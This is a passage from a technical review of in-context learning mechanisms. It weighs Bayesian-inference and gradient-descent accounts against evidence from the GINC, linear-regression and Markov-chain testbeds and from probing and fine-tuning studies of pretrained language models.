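On the hardest version of GINC, with a vocabulary of 150, the LSTM reached 99.2% and the transformers between 92.8% and 98.4%. An ideal predictor should approach 100% with enough demonstrations if the theorem's conditions hold, so the transformers, which GINC is meant to help us understand, were further from the Bayesian ideal than the LSTM. Some of the smallest transformer's deficit probably comes from training, since Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) replicated the setup in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* and observed that the smaller models had not converged.

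But insufficient training doesn't explain the gap between the LSTM and the 12-layer transformer. The LSTM was slightly worse at predicting held-out documents, with a loss of 1.35 against 1.33, yet it was almost 15 points more accurate on prompts. Prompts are rare under the training distribution, so two models can be about equally close to the ideal on documents and still perform very differently on prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which reviews the Bayesian accounts, argues more generally that good average loss is not enough to infer Bayesian behavior.

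A model still less like a transformer also handles GINC. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) used a clone-structured causal graph, a restricted hidden Markov model. Each token has several "clones", hidden states that always produce that token but occur in different contexts. The word "bank" might have one clone that follows "river" and another that precedes "robber". Training adjusts the probabilities of moving between clones through expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities. The model has no layers or attention, and people can read its circuits directly.

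With 50 clones per token, the graph learned on GINC had five clusters, one for each concept. Given a prompt, the model finds the most probable path through the clones and predicts the next token on that path. It uses a single path instead of averaging over concepts like the formula above, but the two give similar answers when one concept has nearly all the weight. Accuracy with ten-token demonstrations was about 97% to 98% with 50 clones per token and about 70% with 10. Like the transformer, the model failed on concepts absent from its training data.

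The similarity has limits. Swaminathan and colleagues describe their accuracies as matching the patterns in LSTMs and transformers, but with ten-token demonstrations the 50-clone model scored 97.5% without any demonstrations and 97.8% with 64. Nearly everything it needed was in the query. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) gives comparable figures for an LSTM and a transformer on shorter demonstrations, where there is more room to improve:

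| Model | 3 tokens: none | 3 tokens: one | 3 tokens: eight | 5 tokens: none | 5 tokens: one | 5 tokens: eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.2% | 48.8% | 59.5% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 42.6% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Clone graph, 50 clones | 53.4% | 44.5% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 89.4% |
| Clone graph, 10 clones | 50.9% | 35.1% | 36.0% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% |

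The one-shot dip on three-token demonstrations is clear in the LSTM and both clone graphs, but the transformer's dip of 1.4 points is about the size of the sampling error. The transformer then improves with more demonstrations, while the other three never get back to their zero-shot accuracy, even with 64 demonstrations. The LSTM is also less accurate than the transformer here, though it was more accurate in the original experiments on ten-token demonstrations. The accuracy of a transformer variant with a discrete bottleneck rose from 42.6% to 46.4% with the first demonstration. So the dip is poor evidence that a system works like a transformer, and how accuracy changes with more demonstrations separates these models better.

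The shared failure on unseen concepts is more informative, but it is evidence against only some rival explanations. A general procedure that estimated transition probabilities from the prompt alone should have handled new concepts to some extent, so the failure counts against that explanation. The failure doesn't distinguish between the many ways of retrieving something learned in training, and the clone graph and the transformer presumably use different ones.

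Researchers have proposed other mechanisms for the same kind of data. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same mixture of hidden Markov models but describes the prediction as kernel regression, which averages the demonstrations' answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on GINC can form a task vector when an extra term in the training loss rewards it for doing so. If the training objective can change how a transformer represents the task, the GINC data alone do not determine the mechanism.

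Swaminathan and colleagues also argue that inferring a known concept covers only part of in-context learning. They trained clone graphs on 13 operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list, and tested them on tokens that had never appeared with those operations. Inference over the hidden states alone could not find the right operation. With an added step called rebinding, which attaches new tokens to the slots of a learned circuit, the largest model scored 91% after one demonstration. Language models can also apply familiar operations to unfamiliar symbols. A Bayesian account could include this by treating every possible assignment of tokens to slots as a hypothesis, but that would involve much more than choosing among five concepts.

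### Testing pretrained models for exact Bayesian prediction

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested pretrained models with a property that exact Bayesian learners must have on exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. Coin tosses are an example. For all *n* and *k*, the learner must satisfy

P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)

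This is the martingale property. If a learner generates future data from its own predictions and then updates on that data, its predictions should not change on average.

If a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses, the smoothed count rule from the worked example gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the rule generates the fifth toss itself, it gets heads with probability 2/3 and moves to 5/7, or tails with probability 1/3 and moves to 4/7. The average of the two predictions is still 2/3, so the rule passes the test. A predictor that uses only the last four tosses can fail. If the toss that drops out of its window was heads, its average prediction falls from 0.75 to about 0.69. Failing the test rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data. Raw counting also passes, since 0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75, so passing would not have established a Bayesian mechanism.

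Falck and colleagues gave language models sequences of coin tosses, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and short statements about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They had the models continue each sequence many times and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. One statistic measured whether the average value drifted during a continuation, and another measured whether changes in the values were correlated with earlier values. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

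On coin tosses, most models stayed within the reference model's range when they continued 50 tosses with 25 more, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Models left the range more often when they added 100 tosses instead of 25. On the Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even on the shorter continuations, and on the patient data both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. A third check measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

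Falck and colleagues conclude that their evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The evidence from long continuations is the weakest because, as they point out, a model with a small probability of departing from the Bayesian rule at each step will probably do so somewhere along a long path. If that probability is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore rely mainly on short continuations and remove outliers, and the violations on the Gaussian and patient data can't be dismissed for this reason.

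More seriously, the test assumes a learner that treats order as irrelevant, which limits how far the result applies to Xie and colleagues' account. Order matters in natural text, and an exact Bayesian learner trained on it would give some probability to a list of numbers drifting upward or alternating. Such a learner could violate the martingale property while following Bayes' rule. The ideal predictor for GINC could also fail the test. The results are strong evidence against the claim that these models do standard Bayesian inference on independent observations, but weaker evidence against the claim that they approximate the posterior predictive distribution of their training text.

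*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that failures of exchangeability refute exact equivalence. It argues that a model's predictions can still be close enough to those of a Bayesian reference that the two would compress a sequence to nearly the same length. This weaker claim is sensible, but closeness in total prediction error is even weaker evidence about mechanism than an exact match would be.

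### Fitting Bayesian curves

Arora and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They worked out how a Bayesian learner's predictions should improve with the number of demonstrations and fitted the resulting curve to real models. In simplified form, the probability of the right answer after *n* demonstrations is

P(*n*) = [ρ₊*p*₊^(*Kn*+1) + ρ₋*p*₋^(*Kn*+1)] / [ρ₊*p*₊^(*Kn*) + ρ₋*p*₋^(*Kn*)]

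Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the right task and the alternatives, *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of the right answer under each, and *K* is how much the model learns from each demonstration. With ρ₊ = 0.1, ρ₋ = 0.9, *p*₊ = 0.8, *p*₋ = 0.2 and *K* = 1, the probability of the right answer is 0.26 without demonstrations and rises to 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 with one, two, three and four demonstrations.

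They compared this curve with three others that have no Bayesian derivation, on transformers trained on GINC and on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the average error of each fit relative to the average probability, so lower is better.

| Curve | GINC, all points | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
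| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian curve best predicted the rest of the GINC data from the first 5%. It also correctly estimated a roughly uniform prior, since the five concepts were equally common in training. Both results support the Bayesian description of GINC. On the language models, all four curves fit about equally well, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it, because the non-Bayesian curves fit just as well.

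The curve's derivation also treats all demonstrations of a task as identical, so the curve can't represent the effects of their order. A model could therefore violate the martingale property and still follow the curve closely, which means the two papers don't contradict each other.

### Looking for the algorithm inside language models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) investigated the algorithms behind models' outputs. The researchers gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models with four hidden states each. As the context grew, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an oracle that knew the true probabilities. No single known algorithm matched the language models' predictions in every setting. The researchers confidently ruled out Baum–Welch, which explicitly estimates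 the parameters of the hidden Markov model, because at short context lengths it improved differently from the language models.

Three classes of algorithm remained. Two predict from a window of the last few tokens, and the third, spectral learning, keeps a running estimate of the hidden state using the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples. Dai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement all three. They then trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on one fixed hidden Markov model and found that its output weights nearly equaled those of the best linear predictor on a window of eight tokens.

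To see what a pretrained model does, they examined Qwen-3-1.7B. They fitted linear probes to read quantities such as the oracle's belief about the hidden state from the residual stream, and they patched activations from one sequence into another. The two methods often gave conflicting results. When hidden states changed slowly and tokens were noisy, a probe could read the oracle's belief from the first few layers, but patching those layers had no effect, even when the patch replaced the whole vector. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the belief, but patching failed entirely.

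Token-pair frequencies gave a similar result. Probes could read a prediction based on these frequencies in both settings the researchers compared in detail. Patching that prediction changed the output when the latest token nearly identified the hidden state, so that pairs were enough for a good prediction. It had essentially no effect when a good prediction required a longer history. Of the candidate algorithms, prediction from a short window had the strongest causal effect across both settings.

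Dai and colleagues conclude that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference" and instead approximate it from a finite window. The evidence for the window is good, but the first claim seems too strong. In later layers, patching the oracle's belief also steered the output in both settings. A prediction from the last few tokens is correlated with the ideal belief, so a patch that changes one will partly change the other. The detailed comparison also comes from one fairly small model. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* cites earlier evidence that transformers store beliefs about hidden states, but still describes how a model selects the right rule in context as an open question.

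The language models had almost certainly never seen the 75 artificial hidden Markov models, yet most of their predictions came close to the optimum. The GINC transformer, by contrast, failed on five new concepts. The comparison isn't exact, since the language models had up to 4,096 tokens of context and far more varied training. But it suggests that the GINC transformer failed because it was trained on only five concepts, and that selecting a known concept is a poor description of what language models do with a new sequence.

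### What a match with GINC supports

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, offer a better way to test Bayesian claims about testbeds. A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences from a program that first draws a hidden task and then generates data from it. GINC's data are generated this way. Aswadi and colleagues have the trained model continue a prompt many times, then estimate the hidden task from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates approximates the model's posterior over tasks, or its prior if the prompt is empty. In a coin-tossing testbed, both closely matched the correct distributions.

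This is a stricter test than comparing average predictions, because two different posteriors can have the same average. It proved useful in a regression testbed, where the posterior recovered for an unfamiliar prompt matched neither of the two Bayesian predictors being compared. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model departed from both or the method's assumptions failed. Those assumptions include a form of exchangeability, which GINC's hidden Markov models don't satisfy and which Falck and colleagues found that language models violate. It is not known whether the method transfers to language models. Because it uses only generated tokens, the method can show which posterior a model behaves as if it had, but not how the network computes it.

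GINC therefore supports a claim about training data much better than a claim about mechanism. A transformer that had never trained on prompts learned in context when its training documents had persistent hidden concepts, but not when the concepts were removed. The LSTM and the clone graph suggest that the structure of the data matters more than the architecture. This makes the claim about training data more general, but it weakens any inference from GINC's signatures to how a language model works internally. When a language model shows the same signatures, it is reasonable to suspect that it also uses regularities that run through whole documents. To show that it weighs candidate concepts and averages their predictions, researchers would need to find those weights in its activations and change its answers by changing them.

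## Linear regression testbeds and the gradient descent hypothesis

The GINC transformer only had to recognize one of five concepts from its training data. Most regression testbeds draw a new function for every sequence, so the model can't rely on recognizing one from training and has to work out the function from the demonstrations. Using regression testbeds, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations, and that training leads transformers to use their layers this way.

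In their main testbed, a program draws a random weight vector *w* with ten coordinates for each sequence. It then draws ten inputs *x*, whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and labels each one with *y* = *w* · *x*, without noise. Each token contains one input and its label. The last token contains the query and a zero where the label would be, and the model puts its answer in that slot. Training reduces the squared error of the answer.

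This differs from language modeling in two ways. Every training sequence is a few-shot prompt, and the inputs arrive already paired with their labels.

### Writing a gradient step into an attention layer

An attention head has four weight matrices. The key matrix *K* and the query matrix *Q* determine how strongly one position attends to another. The value matrix *V* determines what the head reads there, and the projection matrix *P* determines what it adds to the residual stream. In linear attention, the token *e*ⱼ changes as follows:

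*e*ⱼ ← *e*ⱼ + *P* Σᵢ (*V* *e*ᵢ)(*K* *e*ᵢ · *Q* *e*ⱼ), summed over the demonstrations *i* = 1, …, *N*

Each token has an *x* part and a *y* part, so each matrix has four blocks. Von Oswald and colleagues choose

*K* = *Q* = [*I*, 0; 0, 0], *V* = [0, 0; *W*₀, −*I*], *P* = (η/*N*) *I*

where a semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, *I* is an identity matrix, η is a learning rate, and *W*₀ holds the starting weights of a linear model. With these choices, *K* and *Q* discard the labels, so the attention score is the similarity *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. *V* replaces each demonstration with the starting model's error on it, *W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ. The *x* part of each token stays the same, and the *y* part becomes

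*y*ⱼ + (η/*N*) Σᵢ (*W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)

Now compare this with gradient descent on the average squared error, (1/2*N*) Σ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)². One step from *W*₀ changes the weights by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σᵢ (*W*₀*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢᵀ

The new *y* part is therefore exactly *y*ⱼ − Δ*W* *x*ⱼ. The layer subtracts from each label what the gradient step would have added to the prediction, leaving the part of the label still to be explained. It never stores an updated linear model. If *W*₀ is zero, the query's slot goes from 0 to −Δ*W* *x*, and reversing the sign gives the prediction.

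A second layer can treat the leftover labels as new labels and take another step. On the three demonstrations of the scalar example, with η/*N* = 1/4, the first layer turns the labels 2, −1 and 3 into 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the second raises the prediction from 1.5 to 1.875. Researchers can look for these leftover labels inside a network, since other ways of reaching 1.875 need not produce them.

### What training finds

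The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a learning rate tuned on 10,000 tasks for the gradient step. The losses were identical, and the two responded almost identically to changes in the query.

Different algorithms could still agree this closely, so the researchers also compared weights. After a simple correction of scale, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two gave a layer with the same loss. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient step lost accuracy together. This is good evidence that the layer performs gradient descent, because a layer that had learned least squares would have stayed accurate.

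A single linear attention layer can't do much else, though. Ahn and colleagues proved which weights are best for it when there are *n* noiseless demonstrations, *w* comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the inputs are Gaussian with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along *d* perpendicular directions. The best layer predicts with

*w* = *A* × (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *A* multiplies direction *i* by

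1 / [(*n* + 1)λᵢ/*n* + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/*n*]

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which each direction has its own learning rate. With ten demonstrations and two directions whose variances are 4 and 0.25, the rates are about 0.21 and 1.43. With unlimited demonstrations, they would be 0.25 and 4, the inverses of the variances. The second direction's rate is much lower with ten demonstrations than with unlimited ones, which keeps the layer from relying too heavily on a small sample.

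Mahankali and colleagues proved a similar result for noisy labels. The setting of this layer that performs one gradient step comes closest, on average, to the Bayesian predictor. This explains why training arrived at one gradient step, but not what a less restricted network would learn.

The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues identify a best two-layer network only among those with restricted weights. For networks with more layers, they show that some critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

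The experiments on deeper models are weaker evidence for the gradient descent hypothesis than the single-layer result, because the algorithm that matched them was more flexible and was chosen after plain gradient descent had failed. Trained models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs before each step. It shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that a single learning rate suits all directions better. For two layers with shared weights, GD++ added one tuned parameter, and the match was nearly perfect. For five layers with separate weights, it needed a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer, ten parameters in all. The outputs matched closely, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss.

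Von Oswald and colleagues also put each input and its label in separate tokens, which is closer to how text works. A two-layer model then matched one gradient step, not two. Just before the model's loss dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighboring token, which suggests that this layer was joining each input to its label so that the second layer could take the step. The experiment only worked when the first layer used ordinary (softmax) attention instead of linear attention. This joining step resembles the copying that previous-token heads do, and they suggest that induction heads might be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

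Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to softmax attention and classification. Their one-layer model had to assign points on a sphere to one of five classes, given 100 labeled examples. The trained model closely matched one step of kernel gradient descent, in which nearby examples count for much more than distant ones, with a learning rate that depends on the context. They also describe the more common learned strategy as attending to similar examples and copying their labels. As with linear attention, these are two descriptions of the same computation. Some training runs with the same architecture and task produced a different strategy, in which the model attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

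### The same tasks without attention

The gradient-step construction uses attention to compare the query with each demonstration. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) tested whether networks without attention could also learn tasks in context. It compared plain MLPs, which take in the whole prompt at once, and MLP-Mixers, which alternate between MLPs applied across positions and MLPs applied across features, with transformers trained using the same amount of computation.

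On noisy linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs, all three came close to the error of the best ridge regression with enough compute. With less compute, the transformers did somewhat better, but the results overlapped substantially. The three were also comparable on a classification task that required finding the label of a matching example in the context, though the plain MLPs did slightly better at low compute.

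On regression prompts with more than 26 demonstrations, the plain MLPs did about as badly as a model that always answers zero. The Mixers stayed near the optimum even on very long prompts, while the transformers became somewhat less reliable. Success on long prompts is therefore evidence that a model isn't a plain MLP, but it doesn't show that the model uses attention.

Tong and Pehlevan also varied the number of weight vectors in the training data. When there were few, all three architectures behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those vectors. When there were many, they behaved like ridge regression, which also works for new vectors. The transformers switched with somewhat fewer training vectors than the others. This shift evidently depends more on the training data than on attention, though researchers often study it as a feature of in-context learning in transformers.

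These results show that near-optimal regression is weak evidence for the attention-based version of the gradient descent hypothesis. The LSTM's success on GINC had the same implication for hidden Markov data. The results don't refute gradient descent as a general account, because an MLP might still carry it out by other means. The case for gradient descent in a trained attention layer rests mainly on the weight comparison and the shared failures, neither of which follows from good performance.

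### Two hypotheses about real models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that are easy to confuse:

- **Some weights can do it:** for a given task, there are transformer weights with which in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.
- **Pretrained weights do it:** in any transformer pretrained on natural data, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on any well-defined task.

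In both cases, gradient descent may act on the whole model or on a smaller model implicit in its weights. Shen and colleagues argue that the regression studies support only the first hypothesis. They object that nobody has shown how training would produce the constructed weights. That seems unfair to the single-layer experiments, where training did produce them. But every training sequence in those experiments was a regression prompt, and language models don't train on such data. The second hypothesis is also a very strong claim, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so refuting it would leave open whether some language models use something like gradient descent on some tasks.

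#### The order of the demonstrations

Their first argument concerns order. Suppose that prompting a model with some demonstrations always gives the same output as running a learning algorithm on them and then asking the query alone. For any two orders A and B of the demonstrations, it follows that

output(prompt in order A) − output(prompt in order B) = output(after learning in order A) − output(after learning in order B)

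Full-batch gradient descent averages the loss over all the demonstrations before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. Language models do respond to the order of demonstrations, which rules out exact equivalence between their in-context learning and full-batch gradient descent on the demonstrations.

It doesn't rule out learning that updates on one demonstration at a time. With a learning rate of 1/2, one pass over the scalar example gives *w* = 2 in the original order and 1.625 in reverse. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested two optimizers whose results can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, eight demonstrations from AGNews, a set of news stories sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied much more across orders when it was prompted with the demonstrations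 than when it was trained on them with either optimizer. Qwen-7B and GPT-J, two other open models, showed the same pattern.

This makes those particular procedures unlikely, but the training runs lasted up to 200 passes over the data, and sensitivity to order declined during training. A forward pass that took one large step per demonstration could be far more sensitive to order.

Full-batch gradient descent could also be sensitive to the order of the demonstrations if it acted on the model's internal representations. In a language model, the representation of the third demonstration depends on the first two, so reordering the demonstrations changes their representations. A gradient step that treated all the representations symmetrically could therefore still give a different answer. Von Oswald and colleagues consider gradient descent on learned representations, so this version of the hypothesis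 is not far-fetched.

#### Prompting against fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. They used AGNews, film-review sentiment (SST-2), and two sets of questions about whether one text follows from another (CB and RTE). They put one, two, four or eight demonstrations in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations and gave it only the query. They fine-tuned with four learning rates for 200 passes, computing the loss only on the labels. Some runs updated the whole model, while others updated only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer, as a stand-in for the implicit model.

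They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders produced outputs more similar to each other than to the fine-tuned model's. The gap was about the same in smaller models, down to 1.5 billion parameters.

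Prompting was also usually more accurate. Fine-tuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

These results are strong evidence that prompting LLaMA isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on a handful of examples. They are weaker evidence about whether gradient descent happens inside the forward pass. The regression construction takes at most one step per layer, or 32 in LLaMA-7B, with learning rates that training has adapted to the task. Fine-tuning for 200 passes on eight examples is a very different procedure and tends to overfit. The construction also changes the representations of the labels and leaves the value matrix unchanged, so fine-tuning that matrix only loosely approximates it. Shen and colleagues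 say they couldn't search all possible implicit models.

Low overlap between prompting and one fine-tuned model also can't show by itself that prompting is something other than gradient descent. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and stopping points, most pairs had low overlap too, so two outcomes of gradient descent can differ a lot.

#### Counting zeros in the weights

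The third comparison concerns the weights. In the construction, if the *x* and *y* parts each have 4,096 coordinates (LLaMA's embedding size), the key and query matrices each have 8,192² entries, of which only 4,096 are ones. The rest, more than 99.99%, must be zero. About 75% of the value matrix's entries must also be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA and GPT-J and found far fewer.

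This shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the construction as written. But the construction's exact sparsity comes from the coordinates von Oswald and colleagues chose. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) keeps the first coordinate of a vector and deletes the second. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the matrix for the same operation has 0.5 in all four entries. Von Oswald and colleagues also point out that their construction isn't unique. Only the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the value and projection matrices matter, and many dense matrices have the same products.

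For the same reason, it tells us little that GPT-J's weights kept changing late in training while its few-shot accuracy stayed about the same, since many sets of weights can carry out the same computation. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model would come to divide by the number of demonstrations, as the matrix *P* requires. Softmax attention may do part of this automatically, because the attention weights always sum to 1.

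A fairer test would compare properties that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as a matrix's rank. An even better test would look for the leftover labels in the activations, change them, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Shen and colleagues compared outputs and weights, so they didn't test this.

### Similarity inside the network

Dai, Sun and colleagues had already tried to look inside language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023). They claimed that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the language model itself, which is a stronger claim than the one about regression, where gradient descent acts on a small implicit model. Their evidence was that demonstrations in the prompt and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations change the model's attention in similar ways.

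Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that the measurements exaggerated the similarity. One score compares how the two methods change the output of each attention layer. Dai, Sun and colleagues rescaled every output to length 1 before subtracting the output of the model without demonstrations. To see the problem, call that original output *z*, and suppose that the two methods add unrelated random vectors *r* and *r*′ that are √3 times as long as *z* and perpendicular to it and to each other. Both new outputs are then twice as long as *z*. After rescaling and subtraction, the two changes point along *r* − *z* and *r*′ − *z*. Their cosine similarity is

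|*z*|² / (2|*z*| × 2|*z*|) = 1/4

so two random changes appear related because both contain −*z*. Without the rescaling, the score would be zero. A second score compared entire attention patterns instead of the changes in them, and could be high simply because neither method had changed the pattern much.

Deutch and colleagues corrected both scores and added a missing baseline, a transformer with random weights. Such a network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another source. On five datasets, the corrected score for attention outputs averaged 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models, which removes the support for the original claim. The trained model had a small advantage on attention patterns, averaging 0.22 to the untrained model's 0.15, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

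They also identified a structural problem. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in ordinary fine-tuning, a layer's update depends on gradients that pass back through all the later layers. A forward pass therefore has no obvious way to compute that update. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from that prediction. Across six datasets, this raised the average score for attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and for attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34. The scores are still low, and they warn that the increase may have irrelevant causes. The structural problem doesn't arise in the regression construction, where each layer needs only the leftover labels from the layer before.

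### Context as a change in weights

In 2025 a group at Google revived the idea that a prompt acts like a change to a model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let *a* be the attention output for the query alone, *a*′ the output when the prompt also contains demonstrations, and *W* the first weight matrix of the MLP. They define

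Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|²

Since *a*ᵀ*a* = |*a*|², it follows that

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa* + *W*(*a*′ − *a*) = *Wa*′

The MLP therefore gives the same output whether it receives the context through its input or through a change in its weights. Ordinary multiplication works the same way. If the weight is 3 and context doubles the input from 2 to 4, the result is 12. Keeping the input at 2 and doubling the weight to 6 also gives 12.

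The update has rank one, so it is the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the context one token at a time gives a series of updates with the form of gradient descent, though they explain that any series of additive updates can be written this way. If the weights change by *G* at some step, we can define a loss that is linear in the weights and whose gradient, times the learning rate, is −*G*. Their result holds for any prompt, with or without a task, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

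The equivalence is therefore an identity and can't be evidence that a model has learned a particular mechanism. A Bayesian network, a network that copies labels and an untrained network would all satisfy it. The probability of observing the equivalence is 1 under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses is also 1. Dherin and colleagues state that the weight update describes a computation "never performed on the hardware".

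Two follow-up papers extend the identity to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position and every layer, and includes the normalization steps of standard transformers. Innocenti and Achour checked their formulas on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of current language models such as Gemma and Llama. Its test asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. The altered model gave nearly the same probabilities as the original model had with the prompt, and wrote the same text.

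The procedure first runs the original model with the prompt and records its activations, then solves for weights that reproduce those activations without the prompt, and it has to repeat this for every new token. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and they choose among them partly for simplicity. A successful test confirms the algebra and the numerical precision, but it doesn't show that Gemma learns from prompts by gradient descent.

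Some of the other results from Dherin and colleagues could have turned out differently, so they do count as evidence. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning of the MLP on the same demonstrations. Both reduced error on new inputs at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. This suggests the implicit updates are related to the task, at least in this testbed. Given what Deutch and colleagues found, an untrained network would be a useful baseline here too.

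They also looked for a single weight change that would work for many queries. The identity doesn't guarantee that one exists, because the exact update depends on the query. In a one-layer model trained on regression, they fitted a fixed update to as many as 100 queries. The more queries they used, the better the update approximated the effect of the demonstrations on new queries. If this also held in language models, it would suggest that the context creates a reusable summary of the task, much as function vectors do. It would not show whether gradient descent, Bayesian inference or something else had produced the summary.

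## A Markov-chain testbed that reproduces most known phenomena

GINC and the regression testbeds each reproduce only a few of the behaviors that researchers associate with in-context learning. Park and colleagues tried to reproduce as many of them as possible in one small model. Their Markov-chain testbed is probably the strongest case for judging a testbed by its behavior.

### The task and the six phenomena

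A program creates a fixed set of Markov chains, between 4 and 2,048 depending on the experiment. Each chain has ten states. For each state, the program randomly draws the probabilities of the ten possible next states, with all combinations of probabilities equally likely. To make a training sequence, it picks one chain from the set and generates 512 states from it. A two-layer transformer learns to predict each next state. Every training step uses new sequences from the same set of chains.

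The researchers then test the model on sequences from the training chains and from new ones, usually with 400 states of context. They measure error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the chain's true transition probabilities. They report six phenomena that earlier work had found in other settings:

| Phenomenon | In the Markov-chain testbed | Earlier settings |
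|---|---|---|
| Diversity threshold | Error on new chains drops abruptly at about 64 training chains | Regression and classification testbeds |
| Sudden emergence | Error drops sharply after about 600 training steps, as an induction head forms | Markov-chain testbeds, language models |
| Transience | With 128 training chains, error on new chains later rises again, while error on training chains doesn't | Classification testbeds |
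| Early rise in error | With 16 or 32 training chains, error on new chains rises with more context before it falls | GINC, GPT-3 |
| Weak dependence on correct labels | Early in training, shuffling the context hardly affects predictions | Language models |
| Limited benefit from wrong labels | With a shuffled context, error falls as the context grows, then stops falling or rises slightly | Language models, regression testbeds |

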